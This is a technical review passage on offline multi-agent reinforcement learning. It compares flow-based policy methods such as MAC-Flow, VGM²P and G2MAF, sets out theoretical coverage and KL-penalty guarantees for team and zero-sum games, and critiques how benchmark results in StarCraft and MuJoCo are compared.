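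Lee and colleagues tested MAC-Flow on 34 datasets from 12 environments, with six training runs each. On 15 datasets from the original StarCraft benchmark, MAC-Flow had an average return of 15.6, the same as DoF, a diffusion method that splits one joint diffusion process among the agents. MADiff, which generates whole trajectories for the team, averaged 13.8. On three SMACv2 datasets, DoF averaged 14.0 and MAC-Flow 13.1. On 12 MuJoCo datasets, MAC-Flow averaged 2,749, MADiff 2,430 and OMIGA 1,856. On cooperative navigation, MAC-Flow averaged 65.8 and the best baseline 58.8.

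MAC-Flow's main advantage is speed. On the 18 StarCraft datasets, it chose actions about 14.5 times faster on average than the diffusion methods. Each of its agents needs one pass through a small network, while DoF and MADiff ran 200 denoising steps. A diffusion method with fewer steps would narrow the gap, possibly with some loss of quality. The speedup figure also doesn't apply to OMSD, whose policies need only one pass too.

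### What the distillation step can lose

The individual policies are independent again, so the problem that the joint model solved can return. Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the damage:

$$W_2\big(\pi, \mu_\phi\big) \le \sqrt{\text{distillation loss}}$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. If the value function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the individual policies' estimated value differs from the joint model's by at most $L$ times the $W_2$ distance between them.

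The bound is only useful if the loss can become small. Suppose the data contain two joint actions equally often, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the flow model maps noise with $z_1 > z_2$ to the first and the rest to the second. Agent 1 receives $z_1$ but not $z_2$. If $z_1 = 0$, its target is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and an output of 0 minimises the squared error. If $z_1 = 1$, the target is 1 in 84% of cases and the best output is 0.68. Over all values of $z_1$, agent 1's actions spread evenly between −1 and 1. Agent 2's actions do the same independently, so the joint actions fill the whole square, although the data contain only two of its corners. The distillation loss can't fall below 4/3, and the Wasserstein distance is 1.15.

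Lee and colleagues ran this experiment as a stress test. The joint flow model reproduced both recorded joint actions, but the individual policies became almost uniform. They attribute the failure to the task's structure, which violates the IGM condition, rather than to training.

The calculation also points to another cause, the agents' separate noise draws. Shared noise would work like the key in *Cooperative Policy Agreement*, letting agents with the same observations settle on one joint action.

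The value term in the objective can break a tie between conventions, but it can also push the team towards joint actions outside the data. Lee and colleagues show the benefit in a game where two agents each choose 0 or 1 and the reward is the sum of their choices. The data consist mostly of (0, 1) and (1, 0), with only a few records of the optimal (1, 1). The joint flow model reproduces these proportions, whereas MAC-Flow's individual policies concentrate on (1, 1).

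An additive value function fits this game exactly. In the XOR game, it predicts the same reward of 2 for the unrecorded (B,B), but the actual reward is −2. The preference that doubles the team's reward in this game would therefore lead to the worst outcome in the XOR game.

In a variant of the game, Lee and colleagues mixed matching pairs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), with non-matching ones. The distance between the joint model and the individual policies grew with the share of matching pairs. This distance did no harm here, because the individual policies had moved away from the recorded behaviour to a better joint action.

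The larger benchmarks rarely expose this weakness. On the MuJoCo datasets, Lee and colleagues replaced the joint flow model with a separate one for each agent, and both versions performed well. They kept the joint model for its sample efficiency, lower memory use and faster training. In another test, 3 to 40 agents had to spread out over landmarks. The individual policies copied the recorded trajectories cleanly, but each agent only had to reproduce its own path.

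### Value-guidance MeanFlow: imitation with a label

MAC-Flow still has to balance the value against the distillation loss, and its flow model needs several steps per action during training. *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from April 2026, addresses both problems with a method called VGM²P.

MeanFlow is a variant of flow matching that learns the average velocity over a stretch of the path from noise to action. One step at the average velocity covers the whole path, so the model doesn't need iterative sampling or distillation.

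VGM²P removes the regularisation strength by treating policy improvement as imitation of labelled actions. It labels an agent's recorded action 1 if the action's estimated value is at least as high as that of the action the agent's current policy would choose, and 0 otherwise. The model learns to imitate actions given their labels, and at execution the label is set to 1 for every agent.

The justification is that imitation conditioned on a suitable label equals the closed-form solution for KL regularisation. This requires the probability of label 1 to be proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, which a hard threshold does not satisfy. For the robot at the mouth of the aisle, with its average recorded value as the baseline, every record of going gets label 1 and every record of staying gets 0. The policy conditioned on label 1 therefore always goes, while the closed form at $\alpha = 1$ goes 52%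 of the time. The threshold replaces an adjustable constraint with a fixed and rather loose one, though the policy still imitates only recorded actions.

The method still has a guidance weight, which sets how strongly the label affects the generated action. In the paper's tests, performance changed little over a certain range of this weight, so it seems easier to set than $\alpha$.

VGM²P has no model of joint behaviour. Each agent has its own flow, and the derivation assumes that the behaviour policy is a product of individual policies and that the team's value is a sum of individual values. In the XOR game with three recorded joint actions, such a sum makes B better than A by 1 for both agents. Every record of B then gets label 1. A record of A gets label 1 only if the current policy happens to choose A for comparison. If an agent currently plays B with probability $p$, the next policy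 plays it with probability

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + (2/3)(1-p)} = \frac{1}{3-2p}$$

If we leave out the guidance weight, repeated updates move $p$ from $1/3$, its value under imitation, to $1/2$. The team then plays (B,B) a quarter of the time and earns 0 on average, less than under separate imitation. An expressive model for each agent does not help if the agents' choices are not coordinated.

On 12 datasets from the original StarCraft benchmark, VGM²P averaged a return of 15.3, slightly below MAC-Flow's 15.7 and DoF's 15.9. On SMACv2 it fell well behind, averaging 9.8 against MAC-Flow's 13.1. The paper suggests that the SMACv2 replay data may not be good enough for a method based purely on imitation. On 12 MuJoCo datasets, VGM²P averaged 2,823 and MAC-Flow 2,749, and VGM²P had the highest return on seven. The paper reports that VGM²P's running times were similar to MAC-Flow's on MuJoCo and shorter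 on StarCraft.

OMSD, MAC-Flow and VGM²P all have published results on 11 of these MuJoCo datasets. The table shows their average returns for each robot, excluding the Hopper medium-replay dataset, for which OMSD has no result.

| Method | HalfCheetah, 6 agents | Hopper, 3 agents | Ant, 2 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMIGA | 3,111 | 919 | 1,575 |
| TD3+BC, rerun by Lee and colleagues | 3,517 | 2,362 | 1,525 |
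| MADiff | 3,651 | 2,367 | 1,631 |
| MAC-Flow | 4,295 | 2,535 | 1,761 |
| VGM²P | 4,453 | 2,617 | 1,698 |
| OMSD | 5,015 | 3,508 | 1,705 |

OMSD leads clearly on HalfCheetah and Hopper. However, MAC-Flow uses a default $\alpha$ of 3, while OMSD's settings vary by dataset in the tasks for which Qiao and colleagues list them. They also warn that returns differ noticeably between versions of the MuJoCo simulator.

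The results also don't show that OMSD performs well because it models joint behaviour. Kim and Sycara's B3C, which penalises each agent separately, earned 5,404 on the expert HalfCheetah data and 4,757 on the medium data, compared with OMSD's 5,545 and 4,695. Since the recorded agents in these datasets acted independently, a model of their joint behaviour has little coordination to capture.

### Steering a frozen team at execution time

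All three methods use the value function only during training. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *G2MAF*, use it while the team acts. In this work from September 2026, a flow model trained by imitation proposes a joint action $\boldsymbol{a}$ at each step. A central coordinator then corrects it once:

$$\tilde{\boldsymbol{a}} = \Pi\left( \boldsymbol{a} + \eta\, \frac{\nabla_{\boldsymbol{a}} Q(\boldsymbol{o},\boldsymbol{a})}{\|\nabla_{\boldsymbol{a}} Q(\boldsymbol{o},\boldsymbol{a})\|} \right)$$

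The correction moves the team's joint action a distance $\eta$ in the direction in which the estimated value rises fastest, and $\Pi$ clips the result to the permitted range. Both networks stay fixed. Since the value function takes the full joint action as input, each agent's correction depends on the actions the other agents are about to take.

The formula has no penalty and there is no training after deployment, but the result stays near the data because the proposal comes from a model that imitates joint behaviour, the value function estimates the return of the recorded behaviour and so is trained only on recorded actions, and the step is short. For continuous actions, $\eta$ is between 0.01 and 0.1 for the whole team, so if three agents share a step of 0.1 equally, each moves by 0.058. Clipping does not keep the result near the data, because it enforces only the limits of the action space.

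Zou and colleagues derive the step from an objective with a KL penalty against the frozen policy. G2MAF omits the gradient term that would pull the action back towards that policy's distribution, so only the step length limits how far the action departs from it. On 12 particle datasets, the step was shorter than the typical distance between neighbouring recorded actions in similar states. That makes large departures unlikely, although a short step can still leave the data where the recorded actions lie in a thin band.

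For discrete actions, the method adjusts the logits, the scores from which the policy picks an action. The steps can be large, and useful step lengths in StarCraft were often 10 or more. A difference of 10 between two logits makes one action about 22,000 times as likely as the other, and a step of that length can reverse the choice. Masking excludes illegal actions, but not legal ones that the recorded team would never have combined.

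The correction improved performance on 20 of 24 datasets, with average gains of 9.2% on the particle benchmark and 8.9% on StarCraft. It increased the time per decision from 158 to 167 milliseconds. These gains use the best step length for each dataset. When Zou and colleagues instead chose the step length using the other datasets in the same benchmark, performance improved on 11 of 12 particle datasets but only 7 of 12 StarCraft datasets.

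Their control experiment raises a further doubt, because steps in a random direction gained more than the guided steps on five of the 12 particle datasets. On the medium data for the World task, random steps gained 7.9 points and guided steps lost 3.2. Zou and colleagues ran the two in separate batches of evaluations, so some of this difference is probably noise, but some of the guided gains may be noise too. They also found that the joint value function did better than a sum of individual ones on seven of the 12 datasets.

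At every step, the coordinator has to collect every agent's observation, compute the joint action and send each agent its part. G2MAF in this form therefore can't improve teams whose agents act separately, such as OMSD's or MAC-Flow's, unless the agents can communicate while acting.

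## What can be proved about learning from data under such a penalty?

When a team does badly on a benchmark, the cause may be the method or the dataset. Proofs can distinguish these causes by showing what a dataset must contain before any method can succeed.

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $d^{\pi}(s,\boldsymbol{a})$ the share of time that a policy spends on a state and joint action. The dataset covers $\pi^*$ if the following ratio is finite:

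$$C = \max_{s,\boldsymbol{a}} \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,\boldsymbol{a})}{d^{\mu}(s,\boldsymbol{a})}$$

This condition is called single-policy coverage. If the best policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes one time in ten, and both visit the same states equally often, $C$ is 10. A single learner needs this coverage, because records of other actions do not reveal what the best action is worth. Coverage is also sufficient for one learner, according to earlier proofs that Cui and Du (2022) cite in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*

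### Why games need more than the solution itself

Cui and Du study zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing policy alone. They prove that sometimes no method can find the equilibrium from a dataset that covers it.

In their example, player 1 chooses up or down and wants a high payoff, while player 2 chooses left or right and wants a low one. Two different games fit the same data:

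| Joint action | In the data? | Payoff, game 1 | Payoff, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (up, left) | yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (up, right) | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (down, left) | no | 0 | 1 |
| (down, right) | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is (up, left) in game 1 and (down, right) in game 2. The data contain both action pairs, but a learner cannot tell which game it is in. Suppose it has player 1 choose down with probability $p$ and player 2 choose right with probability $q$. The gap is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best reply. It is at least $0.25(p+q)$ in game 1 and at least $0.5 - 0.25(p+q)$ in game 2. These lower bounds add up to 0.5, so the gap is at least 0.25 in at least one of the games, however many records there are.

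The missing joint action is one that a player could reach by deviating from the equilibrium. Unilateral concentrability therefore requires the data to cover every joint action that arises when one player deviates in any way and the others keep to the equilibrium. Cui and Du prove that this condition is sufficient in zero-sum games and that no weaker one is. If each player has five actions and the equilibrium is deterministic, the data must cover the following numbers of joint actions in a state:

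| Players | Equilibrium only | Equilibrium and single deviations | All joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 25 |
| 4 | 1 | 17 | 625 |
| 8 | 1 | 33 | 390,625 |

If the equilibrium is mixed, meaning that players choose at random, the middle column can be as large as the last one.

### A team with a shared reward needs less

Cui and Du's counterexample does not apply to teams. If both players in the table wanted a high payoff, the best joint action in game 1 would be (down, right), which the data contain. In game 2 it would be (down, left), which the data lack, so game 2 would no longer satisfy single-policy coverage.

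A team whose agents all see the full state is equivalent to one learner that chooses joint actions. That learner has an optimal policy that is deterministic, so the agents can carry it out separately. Single-policy coverage is therefore enough, at least for a learner that evaluates joint actions.

The XOR data with three recorded joint actions meet this condition with $C = 3$, because the best joint action, (A,B), makes up a third of the records. They don't meet unilateral concentrability, because agent 1 can deviate from (A,B) to (B,B), which isn't recorded. A team doesn't need this stronger condition, so the poor scores of OMIGA and CFCQL on this dataset come from the methods, not from a lack of data.

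Team size still matters through its effect on $C$. If the data come from eight robots that each chose among five actions at random, $C$ is 390,625 for any deterministic policy in a one-step problem. If the recorded team was close to optimal, $C$ is close to 1 for a team of any size.

### Pessimism and the cost of a bonus for every joint action

The standard way to use covered data is pessimism, which subtracts an uncertainty bonus from each value estimate. The simpler of Cui and Du's two algorithms works backwards from the last step of an episode of $H$ steps. For each state and joint action, it estimates the value from the records and subtracts

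$$b(s,\boldsymbol{a}) = 4\sqrt{\frac{H^2\,\iota}{n(s,\boldsymbol{a})}}$$

where $n(s,\boldsymbol{a})$ is the number of records and $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor. Player 2 wants low values, so its estimates get the bonus added. Any value below zero becomes zero, which is the lowest possible value because rewards lie between 0 and 1. A joint action without records therefore gets the worst possible value for player 1.

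With high probability, the reduced estimates are lower bounds on the true values, so the learner will not choose a bad action because of an overestimate, though it may underestimate a good one. Its loss is at most about twice the total bonus along the equilibrium policy and its deviations, and this total is small if the data cover them well. The gap of Cui and Du's refined algorithm is of order $\sqrt{C S A_1 A_2 H^3/n}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. $C$ now measures unilateral coverage, $S$ is the number of states, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the numbers of actions and $n$ is the number of recorded episodes.

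With more players, the product $A_1 A_2$ becomes the number of joint actions. Cui and Du (2022) address this dependence in a second paper, *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*. Using a separate bonus for each joint action amounts to assuming that every estimate is wrong in the worst direction, but independent errors largely cancel when a policy averages over many joint actions. Suppose four agents with five actions each choose uniformly at random, and 10,000 records are spread evenly over the 625 joint actions. With a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for one joint action has a standard error of 0.25, but the average over all 625 has a standard error of 0.01. Separate bonuses therefore make the penalty 25 times as large as necessary.

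Their strategy-wise bonus applies to the policy as a whole, which reduces the dependence on the players' action counts from their product to their sum. For eight players with five actions each, that is 40 instead of 390,625. The same paper proves that unilateral coverage is sufficient for any number of players, each with their own rewards.

The benefit is smaller for a shared-reward team, because a deterministic policy takes only one joint action per state, so there is nothing to average. Practical methods for teams rarely use a bonus of either kind, since counting records is impossible when states hardly ever repeat.

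### A KL penalty in place of the bonus

Several papers from 2026 prove that a KL penalty can replace pessimism. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, study zero-sum games with a single decision. Both players pay for departing from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which the learner knows. Player 1 maximises and player 2 minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g(a_1,a_2)\right] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

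where $g$ is the payoff. (These papers write $1/\eta$ for $\alpha$.) Each player's best reply is the closed form for a single learner, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of the behaviour policy.

The penalty makes the equilibrium unique. Suppose there were two equilibria. If both players moved from one to the other, their changes in payoff would cancel, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Only the penalties, which are strictly convex, would remain, so the two points cannot both be equilibria.

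The same argument shows that the equilibrium is stable. Let $E$ be the largest error in either player's average payoff for any action when the opponent plays its equilibrium policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the learned policies differ from the true equilibrium by at most $2E/\alpha$, summing the absolute differences in probability over both players. Without a penalty, a tiny error can switch a player from one action to another.

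Stability also leads to a faster rate. Take one player facing a fixed opponent, whose payoff estimates are wrong by at most $e$. Two of the paper's lemmas together imply that this player loses at most

$$\frac{e^2}{2\alpha}$$

in the penalised objective. With $\alpha = 1$ and $e = 0.1$, that is 0.005. A player without a penalty picks the action with the highest estimate and can lose up to $2e$, or 0.2. The penalised objective is smooth around its maximum, so a small error in the policy costs only the square of that error. Since the average squared error of a least-squares fit falls in proportion to $1/n$, so does the gap.

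The algorithm fits the payoffs by least squares, with no bonus, and solves the penalised game for the fitted payoffs. If unilateral concentrability holds and the function class used for fitting contains the true payoff, the gap is of order $(1/\alpha + 1/\alpha^3)\,C/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. An earlier analysis of KL-regularised games by Ye and colleagues (2024) used pessimism and obtained a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

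To reach a gap of $\varepsilon$, a learner therefore needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ records instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 100 instead of 10,000, times constants that may be large. Each half of the gap is at most $2/\alpha + 10/\alpha^3$ times the squared payoff error, a factor of 12 at $\alpha = 1$ and 10,020 at $\alpha = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a payoff error of 0.01 bounds each half only by about 1, which guarantees little when payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

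### More players and more steps

If each player has its own reward, the game is general-sum and the payoffs no longer cancel. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead uses the independence of players in a Nash equilibrium, which makes the error in evaluating the learned policy cancel the main error in evaluating each player's best reply. This again gives a rate of $1/n$, but the bound contains the factor $e^{m/\alpha}$ for $m$ players. At $\alpha = 1$ the factor is about 3,000 for eight players and 485 million for twenty.

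Finding this equilibrium is also computationally hard in general, so Chen and Zhang give an iterative algorithm that finds a coarse correlated equilibrium instead. In such an equilibrium, players may coordinate their choices, and none gains by committing to another policy in advance. Coordination removes the cancellation, and the rate returns to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) comes closest to covering teams. In an α-potential game, the change in a single function matches what any player gains by changing its own policy, up to a fixed error. For a team, the shared reward minus all the penalties is such a function, and the error is zero. The players can then update separately and still reach an approximate Nash equilibrium at a rate of $1/n$. Unlike a zero-sum game, a team game can have several equilibria under a weak penalty, so the one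 reached may not be the best joint policy. In the game with three equilibria, a team that always plays (A,A) for a reward of 5 can satisfy the theorem, although (C,C) gives 20.

| Source | Problem | Pessimism | Error after $n$ records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Du, first paper | Zero-sum, many steps | yes | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Cui and Du, second paper | General-sum, many steps | yes | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
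| Zhang and colleagues | Zero-sum, one step, KL penalty | no | $1/n$ |
| Chen and Zhang | General-sum, one step, KL penalty | no | $1/n$ (Nash), $1/\sqrt{n}$ (coarse correlated) |
| Chen and Zhang | Potential games, one step, KL penalty | no | $1/n$ |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the fast rate to zero-sum games with many steps in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*. However, the theorem has a restrictive condition. Let $p$ be the smallest positive probability that the reference policy gives to any action. The condition then amounts to

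$$\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{p} \;\le\; \frac{1}{4H^2}$$

A reference policy that ever randomises between actions has $p \le 1/2$, so the left side is at least 0.69, while the right side is at most 0.25. Only a deterministic reference policy can meet the condition, and the KL penalty then forces the learned policy to equal it. The theorem therefore proves the fast rate only when there is nothing to learn, though the rate may also hold under a weaker condition.

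For one learner over many steps, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* also proves a sample complexity of order $1/\varepsilon$ without pessimism. That bound contains the factor $e^{H(H+1)/\alpha}$, which is about $6 \times 10^{47}$ for ten steps ($H = 10$) at $\alpha = 1$. Adding pessimism removes this factor. The improved bound is proportional to the number of actions, which is the number of joint actions when a team is treated as one learner.

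### The penalised game and its reference policy

All the fast rates concern the penalised game. The best policy under the penalty can fall short of the best ordinary reward by up to $\alpha$ times the total KL divergence between the best ordinary policy and the reference policy. Guaranteeing an ordinary loss below $\varepsilon$ therefore requires shrinking $\alpha$ in proportion to $\varepsilon$, which returns the improved bound for one learner from order $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ to order $1/\varepsilon^2$. The fast rates are still useful if staying near the reference policy is a goal in itself.

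The reference policy also doesn't have to be the behaviour policy. A penalty towards some other policy doesn't keep the learner near the data, so the guarantees must rely on coverage conditions to compensate. Chen and Zhang's condition requires data on every joint action that arises when one player deviates and the others follow the reference policy. The learner knows the reference policy, so this condition is easier to check than one based on an unknown equilibrium.

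The XOR game shows how demanding this condition is. In the dataset of three joint actions, if agent 2's reference policy ever plays B, agent 1 can deviate to B and produce the unrecorded (B,B). The same holds with the roles reversed, so the condition is met only if both agents' reference policies always play A. A KL penalty towards that joint policy rules out B completely, so the team stays at (A,A) and gets zero reward.

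Some of the algorithms are also impractical. The basic versions solve a game exactly for every state or context, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues call computationally intractable at scale. The iterative versions make repeated small updates instead, but the remaining error falls only as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. In potential games, Chen and Zhang need $T \ge n^2$ rounds to preserve the fast rate. For 10,000 records, that is at least 100 million rounds.

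### When only a few agents interact

Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL*, reduce the data requirement by assuming something about the reward. An agent's reward has interaction rank $K$ if it is a sum of terms that each depend on that agent's own action and the actions of at most $K-1$ others. With $K = 2$, the reward depends on pairs:

$$r_i(\boldsymbol{a}) = g_i(a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} g_{ij}(a_i, a_j)$$

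The 10,000 records of eight robots acting at random omit nearly all the joint actions, but they contain each combination of two robots' actions about 400 times. A model made of pairwise terms can therefore predict the reward of a joint action that is not in the data. It can also represent two robots blocking each other in an aisle, which an additive value function cannot.

Suppose the learned policies take any action at most $C$ times as often as the recorded agents did. The squared error of the reward model can then grow by a factor of $C^N$ for $N$ agents in general, but only by about $(2(N-1))^{2(K-1)} C^K$ with interaction rank $K$. For $C = 5$, leaving out a constant:

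| Agents | No structure | $K = 2$ | $K = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 390,625 | 4,900 | 4.8 million |
| 20 | 95 trillion | 36,100 | 261 million |

With eight agents, the bound for $K = 3$ is worse than the general bound, so the structure helps only if the interaction rank is small compared with the number of agents.

Zhan and colleagues combine this with behaviour regularisation. Each agent repeatedly improves its policy against the others' current policies, with a $\chi^2$ penalty for departing from its own recorded behaviour. The result is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of the unpenalised game. With $K = 2$, the equilibrium gap shrinks as the fifth root of the model's squared error, so halving the gap requires a squared error 32 times smaller.

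The theorem, like the bounds for CFCQL and partial action replacement, assumes that the recorded agents acted independently, so it does not cover the XOR data. For tasks with several steps, each agent's state must also evolve independently of the others' actions, which is not the case when robots block each other's way.

### Which parts of practice the theory explains

The theory explains why a KL penalty can work without uncertainty estimates if the data cover the reference policy and the relevant deviations. It also helps explain the failures at very small $\alpha$, such as AlberDICE's on the StarCraft map "corridor", since errors in the values then have a much larger effect on the policy.

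The theory explains much less about the methods that researchers train. The fast rates for several players with a shared reward apply only to one-step problems, whereas StarCraft and the warehouse tasks take many steps. Neural networks may not be able to represent the true values, and agents with partial views cannot carry out every policy that a learner with the full state would choose. The convergence proofs for AlberDICE and InSPO assume exact updates, not updates estimated from a finite dataset. The bounds also leave out constants, so nobody can use them to choose $\alpha$ for a given dataset.

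## Do the reported gains hold when methods are compared on equal terms?

The bounds cannot be used to rank the methods that people train, so any ranking has to use benchmark scores. These scores are hard to compare because papers use different datasets, different versions of the same baseline and different amounts of tuning.

### How researchers make and grade the datasets

Most of the evidence comes from StarCraft battles, multi-agent MuJoCo robots, particle tasks such as cooperative navigation, and warehouse robots. Researchers train a team online, record its behaviour and label each dataset by the team's skill. In *Putting Data at the Centre*, Formanek and colleagues surveyed 13 papers and found that most had generated their own data, using different online algorithms and different labels. The table lists some of the main datasets. Wang and colleagues later reused the StarCraft data from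 MADT, a transformer trained on recorded trajectories, for OMIGA.

| Benchmark | First used for | Online algorithm | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | ICQ | DOP | good, medium, poor |
| StarCraft | MADT | MAPPO | good, medium, poor |
| StarCraft | CFCQL | QMIX | expert, medium, medium-replay, mixed |
| MuJoCo | OMIGA | HAPPO | expert, medium-expert, medium, medium-replay |
| Particle tasks | OMAR | MATD3 | expert, medium, medium-replay, random |
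| Warehouse | AlberDICE | Multi-Agent Transformer | expert |

Dataset grades describe the average return at best. In ICQ's data, "good" means an average return of 15 to 20, "medium" 10 to 15 and "poor" below 10. Only three of the 13 papers reported how widely the returns varied.

Datasets with almost the same distribution of returns can still differ greatly in coverage. The same researchers took two public "medium" datasets for the StarCraft map 5m_vs_6m, one from CFCQL and one from their own collection, and selected episodes so that the returns matched almost exactly. Each selection had 4,992 episodes, with a mean return of 12.05 and a standard deviation of 4.36. The same algorithm, trained ten times on each, reached significantly different results. Only 10% of the recorded pairs of state and joint action in the CFCQL data were distinct (about 14,000), compared with 83% in the other dataset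 (about 112,000). This measure combines variety in states with variety in joint actions, so it does not show which of the two made the difference.

### Why StarCraft rarely punishes a per-agent constraint

A per-agent constraint fails when an agent's right action depends on a teammate's choice that it can neither see nor predict. This seldom happens in a StarCraft battle. If two units both do best by firing at the weakest enemy in range, and both can see which one that is, they will hit the same target even if each copies only its own records. Liu and colleagues similarly call the agents' local objectives nearly identical. The data also suit per-agent constraints because each grade usually comes from one trained team whose members acted separately.

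The usual benchmarks also take away little reward for individual mistakes. Lee and colleagues note in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that these benchmarks give frequent rewards, which couple the agents only weakly. If each of five agents independently makes a mistake 10% of the time and contributes a fifth of the reward, the team still earns 90% of the reward on average. If the team succeeds only when all five are right, it earns 59%.

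In the XOR game and on the one-person bridge, an agent cannot tell from its observations which convention its partner will follow, and one mismatch ruins the result.

### Simple baselines on the published datasets

Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024), in *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, examined the papers behind ICQ, OMAR, CFCQL, OMIGA and MADT. No StarCraft map appeared in all five. All five claimed to beat "multi-agent CQL", but they used the name for markedly different algorithms. When the researchers tried two reasonable versions, the one built on MADDPG did better on the map 8m and the one built on QMIX on 5m_vs_6m.

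They also tested the published averages for statistical significance. OMIGA had the highest average on 22 of 24 datasets but was significantly better than every rival on only three. OMAR was significantly better than every rival on two of 12 datasets, and CFCQL on 10 of 32. These counts do not show that the methods are equally good, because a noisy method is hard to distinguish from the others with five training runs. On the Ant expert data, for example, per-agent CQL averaged 1,042 with a standard deviation of 2,022, and the difference from OMIGA's 2,055 was not significant.

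For the main experiment, Formanek and colleagues trained their own baselines on the original datasets and compared them with the scores printed in the original papers. This avoided reimplementing the published methods, for which the code was often incomplete. They could not use every dataset, since some download links were broken and some data had never been public. The baselines were deliberately plain:

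- For discrete actions, they used behaviour cloning and independent Q-learning with a conservative penalty. In the second method each agent learns from its own observations, without value decomposition or the global state. (The paper calls it IQL+CQL, but this IQL is not implicit Q-learning.)
- For continuous actions, they used a per-agent version of TD3+BC built on DDPG, and MADDPG with a conservative penalty.

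They trained each baseline ten times with a fixed number of updates, and kept nearly all settings the same across an environment. The exception was the amount of noise in MADDPG's conservative penalty, which they set for each robot. The better baseline matched or beat the best published result on 35 of 47 datasets. Counting the results in their appendix by source gives:

| Datasets | Number | Matched or beaten |
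|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, from OMAR | 4 | 3 |
| Two-agent HalfCheetah, from OMAR | 3 | 3 |
| MuJoCo, from OMIGA | 12 | 10 |
| StarCraft, from OMIGA | 12 | 9 |
| StarCraft, from CFCQL | 16 | 10 |

The baseline had the higher average on 26 of the 35, an equal average on two, and a lower but not significantly different average on seven.

The headline figure is somewhat generous to the baselines, because it takes the better of two on each dataset. On the ten MuJoCo successes against OMIGA, the imitation penalty was the better baseline five times and the conservative penalty the other five. The difference between them could be enormous:

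| Dataset | DDPG with imitation penalty | MADDPG with conservative penalty | OMIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 3,553 | 82 | 860 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 231 | 1,738 | 774 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 4,764 | −107 | 3,384 |
| Ant, medium-expert | 182 | 1,972 | 1,720 |

Someone with only a fixed dataset would not know which of the two to deploy. OMIGA was never the worst of the three on these four datasets.

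Two of the 47 comparisons also look unreliable. On medium-replay data for the two-agent HalfCheetah, the baselines scored 719 and 669, against 59.5 for CFCQL, although they were level with CFCQL on expert data. A twelvefold gap probably means the scores are on different scales. If the baselines' returns were divided by the average of each dataset and the published ones by an expert's return, the baselines would look much too good on weak data. There is a smaller gap of the same kind on the medium data. Without these two comparisons, the count is 33 of 45, so the conclusion barely changes.

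### The same StarCraft data, method by method

The CFCQL data are the closest thing to a common test, because Liu and colleagues also used them for InSPO. The table gives the share of battles won, averaged over the four maps, for each grade of data. The row for independent learners comes from the re-evaluation, and the other rows come from the InSPO paper.

| Method | Expert | Medium | Medium-replay | Mixed | All 16 |
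|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMAR | 48% | 10% | 7% | 18% | 21% |
| Imitation | 84% | 23% | 16% | 28% | 38% |
| OMIGA | 81% | 21% | 18% | 39% | 39% |
| Independent Q-learning, conservative penalty | 82% | 20% | 26% | 73% | 50% |
| CFCQL | 88% | 35% | 28% | 67% | 54% |
| InSPO | 88% | 28% | 29% | 75% | 55% |

Independent learners, which have no means of coordinating, achieve most of the gain over imitation. Nearly all of their gain comes from the mixed data, where a learner has to distinguish expert play from medium play. That requires a usable value estimate but little coordination.

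If the training runs are independent, their reported spread implies a standard error of about one percentage point for each 16-dataset average. CFCQL's four-point lead over the independent learners is therefore probably real, while the gap of less than one point between CFCQL and InSPO is not meaningful. This calculation accounts for random variation between training runs, but not for how much each group tuned its method.

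Most of these numbers are also second-hand, because Liu and colleagues copied the scores for imitation, OMAR and CFCQL from the CFCQL paper. The 16 scores they list as behaviour cloning are identical, including the standard deviations, to those listed as BCQ in the re-evaluation's appendix. One of the two papers has therefore mislabelled them, and the 38% for "imitation" may be BCQ's result.

### One baseline, several reputations

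The OMAR results show how much a baseline's reputation can depend on who runs it. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, OMAR scored −1,710 on the Ant medium data and −2,993 on the medium-expert data. Lee and colleagues report that the lowest return in medium-replay, the weakest dataset for this robot, is 895, so the learned teams did far worse than any episode in it. Even a weak method could not score this low if it stayed close to its data, so some of the training must have broken down.

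In the AlberDICE experiments, OMAR was the strongest baseline on four of six StarCraft maps. On "corridor" it won 92% of battles and ICQ won 78%. But on good data for the same map, Wang and colleagues measured an average return of 6.74 for OMAR and 15.54 for ICQ. A return of 6.74 is incompatible with a 92% win rate, although both groups took their data from the same public collection.

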